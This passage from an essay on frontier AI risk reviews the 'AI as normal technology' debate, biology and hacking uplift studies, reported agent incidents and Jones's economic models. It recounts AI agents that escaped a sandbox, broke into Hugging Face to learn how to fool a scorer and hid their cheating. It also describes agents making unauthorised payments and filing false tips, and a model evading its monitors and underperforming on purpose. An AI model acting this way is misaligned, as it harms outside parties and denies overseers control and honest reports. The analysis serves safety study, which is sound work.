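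AI development also differs from gambling because a gambler can leave the casino, while a developer who stops is still exposed to whatever its rivals build. Humanity may also die of something else in the meantime, as in Baum's example of the machine that might prevent another disaster. People who refuse to develop AI can change their minds later, so one reader overstated the case in concluding that refusal is the real all-or-nothing bet. The comparison with gambling still gives a sound reason to distrust the record of earlier inventions as a guide to AI, because a gambler who has done well from many small bets has learned nothing about whether to risk everything at the same odds.

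### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can avoid any such bet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but left people in control. They expect AI to do the same over decades.

Their first reason is that AI's benefits and risks both arise mainly when people put it to use, which happens slowly. Somebody has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned the factories around production lines. People adopt new methods even more slowly where errors have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed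 about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether an offender will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

Caution of this kind is often justified, because slow adoption gives people time to find a system's faults before they depend on it. For example, the health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool had partly been detecting the doctors' own diagnoses.

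The second reason concerns control. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI capabilities will probably grow indefinitely but think people can limit how much power AI systems acquire. MIRI doubts that anyone could keep power from a superintelligence, so it thinks the outcome depends entirely on the system's goals.

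Engineers already have many ways to limit a program's power. They can give it access only to what its task requires, audit and monitor its actions, make those actions reversible, stop it automatically when it crosses a limit, and have simpler, more reliable programs supervise it. Organisations also test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

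A deceptive system might pass all the minor tests and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect it. They also expect careless companies to lose out in the market. The cautious Waymo leads in self-driving cars, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They offer social media as a counterexample, because its harms are hard to trace and regulators acted late. They leave out military AI, which is a serious gap because armies have strong reasons to give fast systems real power.

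Their third recommendation is resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm wherever it comes from. Against email fraud, they would rely on email filters, safer browsers and trained staff, because an AI model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Against engineered germs, they would restrict access to dangerous materials and screen orders for them.

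Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can have powerful AI through licences or bans on openly released models. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling, so governments would have to enforce the limits ever more harshly. The limits would also leave a few companies in control of the technology, and a flaw in one model could expose everyone who relied on it. If AI is normal, drastic measures would concentrate power and restrict freedom to prevent a disaster that would not have happened anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the opposite mistake is also possible. Open models would help people cope with normal AI, but releasing them could also let loose a superintelligence that nobody can control.

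*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system's goals lead it to cause a disaster that nobody intended, a "speculative" risk. It compares this risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further observations settled the matter. On this view, research might likewise show that the risk from misalignment is zero. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects that the risk is more like that of nuclear war, which further research cannot settle. The objection seems at least partly right, because the safety of an AI system depends on how its developers build it, whereas astronomers do not affect an asteroid's path. And if research can settle the risk, that is an argument for finishing the research before building the system.

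### Replies, concessions and the attacker's shortcut

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about recursive self-improvement, which it expects to produce systems so capable that claims about what AI cannot do become irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) answers that the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. They also think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely than slightly wrong.

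The guide separates their economic argument, which relies on slow adoption, from their safety argument, which is that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. A reader can accept one without the other. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed with them about jobs but considered AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what companies can release.

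Narayanan and Kapoor replied to him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They argue that openly released models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain only a few months. Software that finds security flaws far faster than people can has been freely available for years, and defenders made it one of their main tools. But they do not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they think hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk. They also admit that resilience requires laws, money and coordination between agencies, and that the American government has a poor record on these.

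Their most important clarification is that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control could also act without anyone adopting it. Slow adoption therefore protects people only from systems that stay where their owners deploy them. For any other system, the case that AI is a normal technology depends on how good the defences are.

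*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that adoption may be slow but denies that this makes AI normal, since the delay reflects how institutions work more than the technology itself. It also challenges the idea that people who use AI will keep up with it. The chess champion Garry Kasparov argued from 1998 that a human and a computer together would beat the best computer alone, but by about 2013 the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is a special case because it rewards fast calculation. The essay answers that predicting the shapes of proteins does not depend on speed, yet AI raised the accuracy of those predictions from about 40 percent to about 90 percent.

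Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions that bear on this dispute. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to the critical essay, both predictions are already false or soon will be. But Narayanan and Kapoor set a demanding standard for persuasion. They gave little weight to an experiment in which AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway.

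Part of the disagreement is over the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which machines take over large parts of most jobs, would be highly abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title.

### Evidence for and against each premise

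Each premise of the irreversibility argument makes a claim about the world, so observations can count for or against it.

| Premise | Would count against it | Would support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems pursue goals persistently | Systems finish months-long projects but drop them at once when told to | Systems find ways around limits in order to finish ordinary tasks |
| Copies spread beyond control | Defenders reliably find and stop every stray copy of a capable system | A capable copy keeps running for months and nobody can stop it |
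| Systems resist correction | More capable systems accept shutdown and retraining more reliably, even when they could avoid it | More capable systems get better at hiding their aims or undermining retraining |
| AI speeds up its own development | AI does most AI research, but new generations arrive no faster | Each generation arrives sooner as AI does more of the research |
| The worst failure is irreversible | Serious failures of very capable systems stay local, and people repair them | A failure spreads faster than people can contain it |

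Resistance is the hardest of these to test, because a system hiding a bad goal would try to behave well. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a system has such a goal, and a 90 percent chance that it passes a given test if it does. A pass lowers the probability of a hidden goal only from 50 to 47 percent. More tests help if they are independent, but a system that can recognize one as a test may recognize the others too. Looking inside the system would provide better evidence, but MIRI quotes specialists at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who said in 2024 that they were still far from understanding what happens there.

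Nielsen gives three reasons why the danger as a whole is hard to demonstrate. If people can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it did not require a superintelligence. A convincing enough warning would lead people to prevent the disaster, so it would never happen. People who think of a workable route also have good reason to keep it to themselves. These points explain why the evidence may stay weak even if the danger is real, but they would explain weak evidence equally well if the danger were imaginary.

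In 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Aaronson, in *Quips are what I've got*, asked the signatories whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press, radio or aircraft. An argument based only on unknown consequences would have stopped them. The irreversibility argument would not have, because nobody had reason to think a printing press would resist repair or design a better press. Aaronson also said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might lead him to support a pause. Governments similarly acted on boilers after accidents, and acting after an accident is a reasonable rule for AI too if people survive the first major failure.

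## What does the evidence so far show about the risks of frontier AI?

Frontier AI has done harm, but the documented cases are small, and the victims could repair most of the damage. In the best-known case, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, although nobody had told them to. An agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Evidence about the catastrophes people fear most is much weaker. The largest experiment on whether AI helps amateurs make viruses used models from mid-2025, and too few participants succeeded to settle the question.

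### Novices in a virus laboratory

AI models do well on written biology tests, so some researchers worry that the models could teach amateurs to make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters.

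Nobody taught the participants any techniques. They had to find out how to do each task and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that makes cells glow green. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

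These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. They are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. The work proved much harder, so the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

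Results on the separate tasks favour AI slightly. In the AI group, 69 percent of people learned to grow cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the AI group did it about six days sooner. It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. Their best estimate is that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

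Both groups said that YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model. A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people get from watching and practising it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis of the participants' chats by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that the models had also often given wrong advice. A mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right. So part of the novices' difficulty in the trial came from errors that newer models make less often. But the comparison tested only the advice, and a novice might still fail to carry it out.

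Tacit knowledge may also be a weaker barrier than it sounds. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological harm takes only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. However, about nineteen in twenty participants failed to complete the three tasks, even though the organisers had spared them the real obstacles of obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate stages into one process.

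Even a modest boost could matter if the harm were large enough. Suppose that, without AI, there were a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that killed 10 million people. The expected loss would be 10,000 deaths a year, and AI that made such attacks 1.4 times as likely would add 4,000. The trial can't be used to estimate the real risk, because it did not measure how many people would attempt an attack or whether help with single tasks carries over to building a whole weapon. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

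### People who already have laboratories

Studying amateurs may miss a more immediate risk. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, says experts see that risk in organisations that already have the staff and equipment to develop biological weapons. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, points out that AI would amplify the expertise such groups already have. The trial did not test this effect, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience.

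In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use its model Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. One group planned to mutate a highly dangerous bird flu virus so that it would spread more easily among mammals. The plan resembles the 2011 experiments, and legitimate laboratories still do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so the request alone doesn't prove bad intent. Digi24 also describes a suspected 2025 plot in India to make the poison ricin. The suspects had asked chatbots questions, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

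No public evidence shows an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, obtaining the materials or running unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous germ, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that the risk is hard to measure because researchers have no good way to test how much AI helps along the whole path to an attack. Information is one small step, and the attacker would still have to get the materials, then build, test and release the weapon.

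RAND's researchers tested several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found them about as capable as frontier models. The models' safeguards were also easy and cheap to remove. A company's restrictions on its own chatbot therefore protect the public only as long as the openly available models are clearly less capable.

### Breaking into computers

Researchers can test hacking much more directly, because they can build a copy of a company's network and let an AI attack it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the longest hacking tasks that models can complete without help. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The tasks become 2.8 times as long each year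 at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends by a wide margin, though AISI could not tell whether this marked a new, faster trend.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attacks on both of AISI's simulated networks. It completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in three of ten attempts. The figures come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

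Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent, so the gap between the two models could be partly luck. The models also began each test with access to the network, which real attackers have to gain for themselves. Even so, completing dozens of linked steps is much harder than answering questions about hacking, so the evidence on misuse is stronger for hacking than for biology.

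OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was judging its own product, and had some reason both to understate the danger and to advertise the ability. Events two months earlier had already given outsiders reason to believe this claim.

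### The attack on Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models as agents on 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on the hardest tasks got onto the internet and set up a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work.

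Two non-profit groups that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the tasks, but they believed that the automatic scorer would reject an answer if it detected the cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were wrong about the scorer, and the attack gained them nothing.

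The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data and login credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the attacker, reported no sign that the agents had tampered with the site's public models and data. The company rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. Agents also copied some private test data to a public page and later took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its products and customers' data were unaffected. The harm was modest for a break-in of this size, although the exposure of private data can't be undone.

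The damage is less worrying than how long the problem lasted. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and the security staff repaired it without understanding what the agents had been doing. OpenAI then resumed the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warning signs. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

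Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that usually takes days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the material. The company then switched to an open-weight model running on its own machines. Openly available models make misuse easier but can also help the victims, which is one reason it is hard to say how much they add to the overall risk.

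The attack supports one premise of the argument that a superintelligence might be beyond repair, namely that AI systems that pursue a task persistently will look for ways around the limits on them. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. OpenAI found that an earlier stage of training had rewarded probing for hidden files and evaluation code, and that this probing had become more common during that stage. The attack gives much less support to the premise that a failure would be irreversible, since people stopped the agents and Hugging Face repaired its systems. This recovery is only weakly reassuring, because the premise concerns far more capable systems.

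Some agents tried to hide the cheating in the records of their work. But METR and Redwood found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and that their attempts to show false results in the records were easy to notice. The two groups studied about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Under their agreement with OpenAI, they did not examine the extent of the damage or the company's safeguards. Public information about the harm therefore comes mainly from the two companies involved.

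### Incidents that took months to find

By mid-October OpenAI had published details of 19 incidents. Most were from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered many of them months later. In one case an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked its request. In another, from June, an agent used someone else's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something it needed to finish a task. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

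On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed similar trouble with its agents, which had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form against instructions, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. Cross (2026) reports these cases in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, along with a Salt Security survey in which nearly half of the security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an AI agent in the past year. The survey result deserves caution because it combines suspicions with confirmed cases and Salt Security has a product to sell.

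Manifold Security, another company in the business, provides a more useful count. It lists 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, about four a month, in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. The median time from the first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* adds that only 12 percent of the reports named the exact model and version, and 24 percent fully explained the cause.

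The true number of incidents is probably much larger. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of security breaches by their agents, though it doesn't break these down by severity. It is also hard to judge the risk from a count of incidents without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. Airlines divide their fatal accidents by millions of flights, but AI companies have not published comparable totals, so nobody outside them can tell whether four known incidents a month is a high rate.

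People are learning from these failures, including people who were not involved. Several large American banks have limited what their own agents can access and how long they can work, and have planned how to shut them down. No bank had suffered such an incident by late November, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). One of its sources said the attack on Hugging Face had also slowed the banks' adoption of the latest models, which delays the benefits of using them.

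### Repairing known faults

The best evidence that developers can correct AI as engineers corrected boilers and airliners comes from an experiment in which AI made the corrections. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten kinds of misbehaviour, including lying under pressure, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

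For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain a model, and tested each proposal for about half an hour on a single chip. They worked for up to two days. A separate program scored the retrained models on three to five tests and rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour the training had closed. The researchers combined the tests so that a method that produced no gain on one test scored zero overall.

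The agents reduced all ten faults, and the improvements held on tests the agents had never seen. Their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones they had practised on. But most of the models were tiny compared with frontier systems, and the agents only partly fixed the faults. In two runs on the habit of agreeing with users, they closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

The agents also outperformed 28 experienced safety researchers, who submitted ideas for seven of the faults. On every one, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best.

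A further test was closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training material for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. All three researchers work for Anthropic, take part in its fellowship programme or collaborate with people who do, so independent replication would be valuable.

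All of this depends on good tests. Chen and colleagues caution that agents cannot repair a fault that nobody has noticed, because they would have no way to measure their progress. Agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope that chance would raise its score. The researchers caught these attempts and excluded them from their main results, but an agent that cheated more subtly might have escaped notice.

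*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even honest agents could lead developers to release a dangerous model in the belief that they had made it safe. Much safety research has no clear test of success, so agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI systems can spot. The experiment by Chen and colleagues does not address this problem, because they deliberately chose faults that existing tests could measure.

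### A better-behaved model that is harder to watch

Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. Investigators learned from these notes why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own work, OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its notes.

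When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which people asked for the evasion, and it found no sign of secret codes in the notes. Still, Astra's official technical report, quoted in the essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that the notes also became less revealing on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI's score for how well a model can control what it writes in its notes rose from 16.1 percent for Sol to 60.9 percent for Astra, according to Forkast.

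A fall in flagged misbehaviour is weaker evidence of improvement if monitors also miss more of it. To use invented figures, if monitors caught 80 percent of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40 percent of Astra's, they would flag Astra half as often even if it misbehaved just as much. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra improved, including tests of whether it stays within its permitted scope. Astra is probably better behaved than Sol, but because it also seems harder to monitor, how much better is uncertain.

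Astra's design may make monitoring even harder. The model repeats some of its computation internally before writing anything, which leaves less for people to read. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI now monitors every customer task in which Astra uses tools, and it acknowledges that developers will need ways to check a model without relying on its notes.

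So experience has reduced the risk from faults that people can see and measure more than the risk from faults that a model might hide. The recent record of incidents is also inconclusive. Most of the 19 that OpenAI disclosed date from May or June, which might mean that its new precautions have worked. But the company took two or three months to discover several of them, so it may not have found the autumn's incidents yet. In one incident on 6 October, an AI that grades other models tried to submit fraudulent reports, so the problem had not gone away.

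### How little time there is to learn

AI developers have much less time to learn from failures than airlines did, which flew each generation of jets for years before the next one replaced it. Help Net Security cites METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI estimates a slightly slower rate for hacking tasks. At that rate, the hacking tasks AI can complete become 1.4 times as long in the 70 days that a typical incident takes to become public. OpenAI released Astra in September, the same month it discovered the unauthorised cryptocurrency payment by a model of the Sol family.

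These trends measure what AI can do in tests and do not prove that AI is speeding up its own development, but the repair experiment by Chen and colleagues provides some direct evidence. They spent about $4 an hour running AI agents and paid human researchers $150 an hour. Telling the agents to start from a human idea did not improve the results. One kind of AI research, in which a computer can check the answer quickly, can therefore already run largely without people.

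But people still chose the faults, approved the tests and built the system the agents worked in. As in drug development, the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest.

Faster research would not necessarily make AI safer. Chen and colleagues expect that some serious faults will appear only when agents work for days at a time, and that testing each attempted fix will then be slow and expensive. Developers can often measure gains in ability much sooner. In that case, safety would keep improving but fall further behind ability, and people would be less able to correct each new model than the one before.

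Some people in the industry think the decisive change is close. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves until humanity lost control, according to Common Dreams. The same article reports that the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein thinks no superintelligence is coming and the real danger is the people who control the software. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. All three are making predictions, and the measurements so far are compatible with any of these views.

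### AI beside four older technologies

The table compares frontier AI with increasingly powerful bombs, enhanced pathogens, nuclear power and supersonic airliners. M marks statements based on measurements or recorded events, and A marks those based on argument or on estimates that nobody can check.

The risks of supersonic flight and nuclear power have mostly been measured, because both have been in use for decades and their accidents were limited. The risks of enhanced pathogens are only partly measured. Laboratory leaks are not uncommon, according to a history in the medical journal *BMJ* listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, but people still dispute how likely one is to start a pandemic. AI is more like enhanced pathogens, because people have measured its small harms but can only argue about the largest. It also changes faster than these other technologies, so measurements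 of one model may be a poor guide to the next.

| | Frontier AI | Larger bombs | Enhanced pathogens | Nuclear power | Supersonic airliners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | M: 59 publicly reported agent incidents in 15 months, rate per task unknown. A: the chance of a catastrophe | A: 0.1 to 1 percent a year for nuclear war with bombs of any size | M: laboratory leaks happen. A: estimates of expected deaths per laboratory each year run from almost none to 1.4 million | M: three famous accidents in about 70 years | M: one fatal crash in roughly 90,000 flights |
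| Worst case | M: stolen data and credentials so far. A: human extinction | A: fires across an area the size of France from one 10,000-megaton bomb | A: a pandemic that kills many millions | M: about 30 deaths within months of Chernobyl. A: several thousand later deaths from cancer | M: 113 deaths in one crash |
| Reversibility | M: Hugging Face rebuilt its machines. A: people may be unable to correct a superintelligence | M: governments retired the largest bombs. A: nobody could undo the damage from using one | A: nobody could recall a virus once it spread, though vaccines might limit the deaths | M: countries can close plants, but contamination lasts for decades | M: the noise ends when the flights do |
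| Who bears the harm | M: outside companies and public agencies as well as the developer. A: everyone | A: the people under attack and anyone downwind, including allies | A: people everywhere, wherever the laboratory is | M: workers and people living near the plant | M: passengers and people under the flight path |
| Learning from failure | M: training reduced ten known faults, but Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. A: there may be no second try with a superintelligence | M: tests showed what single bombs do. A: nobody can rehearse a nuclear war | M: laboratory accidents led to a pause in funding in 2014. A: nobody can safely test a pandemic | M: engineers modified reactors after accidents, but had few to learn from | M: investigators could examine the wreckage |

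## How much risk would the gains from AI justify?

Economists and philosophers have built models to find the point where the danger from AI outweighs its benefits. The highest acceptable chance of extinction in these models ranges from almost zero to almost 100 percent. Most of that range comes from different assumptions about how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer and how much AI would lengthen lives. The models cannot estimate the actual chance of catastrophe, and experts' guesses differ by a factor of more than 200.

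### When to stop

Jones, the economist who wrote about weak links, set out the best-known model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, he began with rough calculations out of curiosity, and the result surprised him.

Suppose AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g*, and each year of using it carries a chance *d* of killing everyone. After *T* years, the chance that anyone survives is e^(−*dT*), and survivors consume e^(*gT*) times as much as at the start. Jones simplifies this by assuming that all the growth and danger come at once, and that survivors' consumption then stays constant forever.

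Let *u*(*c*) be the well-being that a person gets from consuming *c*, with death counting as zero. Society should choose *T* to make e^(−*dT*) × *u*(*c*) as large as possible. Another year of AI adds *g* × *c* to consumption, and each added dollar brings a little well-being, *u*′(*c*). The same year carries a chance *d* of losing all of *u*(*c*). The gain and the expected loss are equal when

*d* × *u*(*c*) = *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), or *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*d*.

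The left side of the second equation is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. People should keep using AI until that value reaches *g*/*d*.

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. He sets *g* at 10 percent, five times the normal American growth rate, and *d* at 1 percent. Another year of AI raises consumption by $4,000. A 1 percent chance of losing $250,000 is an expected loss of $2,500, so the year is worth the risk. If *d* were 2 percent, the expected loss would be $5,000, and people should stop at once.

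When *d* is 1 percent, *g*/*d* is 10, so people should continue until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* starts at 1. To reach 10, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so people would be accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction.

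The curvature of utility measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has a curvature of 1. With a curvature of 2, well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to its starting level, so well-being starts at 6 and never reaches 7, however rich people become. The value of a year of life is then 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 percent. That takes about four and a half years and carries a total risk of about 4 percent.

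The table applies Jones's formula to other levels of yearly risk, with growth still at 10 percent.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Logarithmic utility | Curvature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 years, 61% total risk | 27 years, 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4.4% |
| 1.5% | 7 years, 10% | 11 months, 1.4% |
| 2% | Stop at once | Stop at once |

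With logarithmic utility, a smaller yearly risk leads people to accept a larger total risk, because they run that risk for many more years. No economy could grow by 10 percent a year for 940 years, so this result is a reason to doubt logarithmic utility when the gains are enormous.

Whatever the curvature, AI is worth starting only if *d* is less than a sixth of *g*. If AI added half a percentage point to growth, as in Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast, the chance of extinction would have to be below about 1 in 1,200 a year. That much growth would justify much less risk than the 10 percent growth in Jones's example.

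### Longer lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk of extinction when people start using AI. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half as many deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half as many deaths |
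|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a curvature of 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing. With a curvature of 2, infinite consumption would raise well-being only from 6 to 7, which alone would be worth a one-in-seven chance of death. But ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same improvement, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that with a curvature above 1, society should tolerate very little risk of extinction no matter how much AI speeds up growth.

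Saving lives makes a much bigger difference, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts each future year by 1 percent, on top of a 1 percent annual chance of dying, so a lifetime counts as 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. People could accept a 25 percent risk of immediate death for that improvement alone.

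This calculation assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1 percent forever. If other medical research would halve it after 30 years anyway, the 25 percent falls to about 11 percent. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends on how much sooner AI would bring the cures, and on whether narrower and safer systems could find them too.

Jones also leaves out the possibility of waiting for AI to become safer, although he recognises that waiting may be best. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. In the corrected version, pausing is worthwhile in some cases.

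### The risk of standing still

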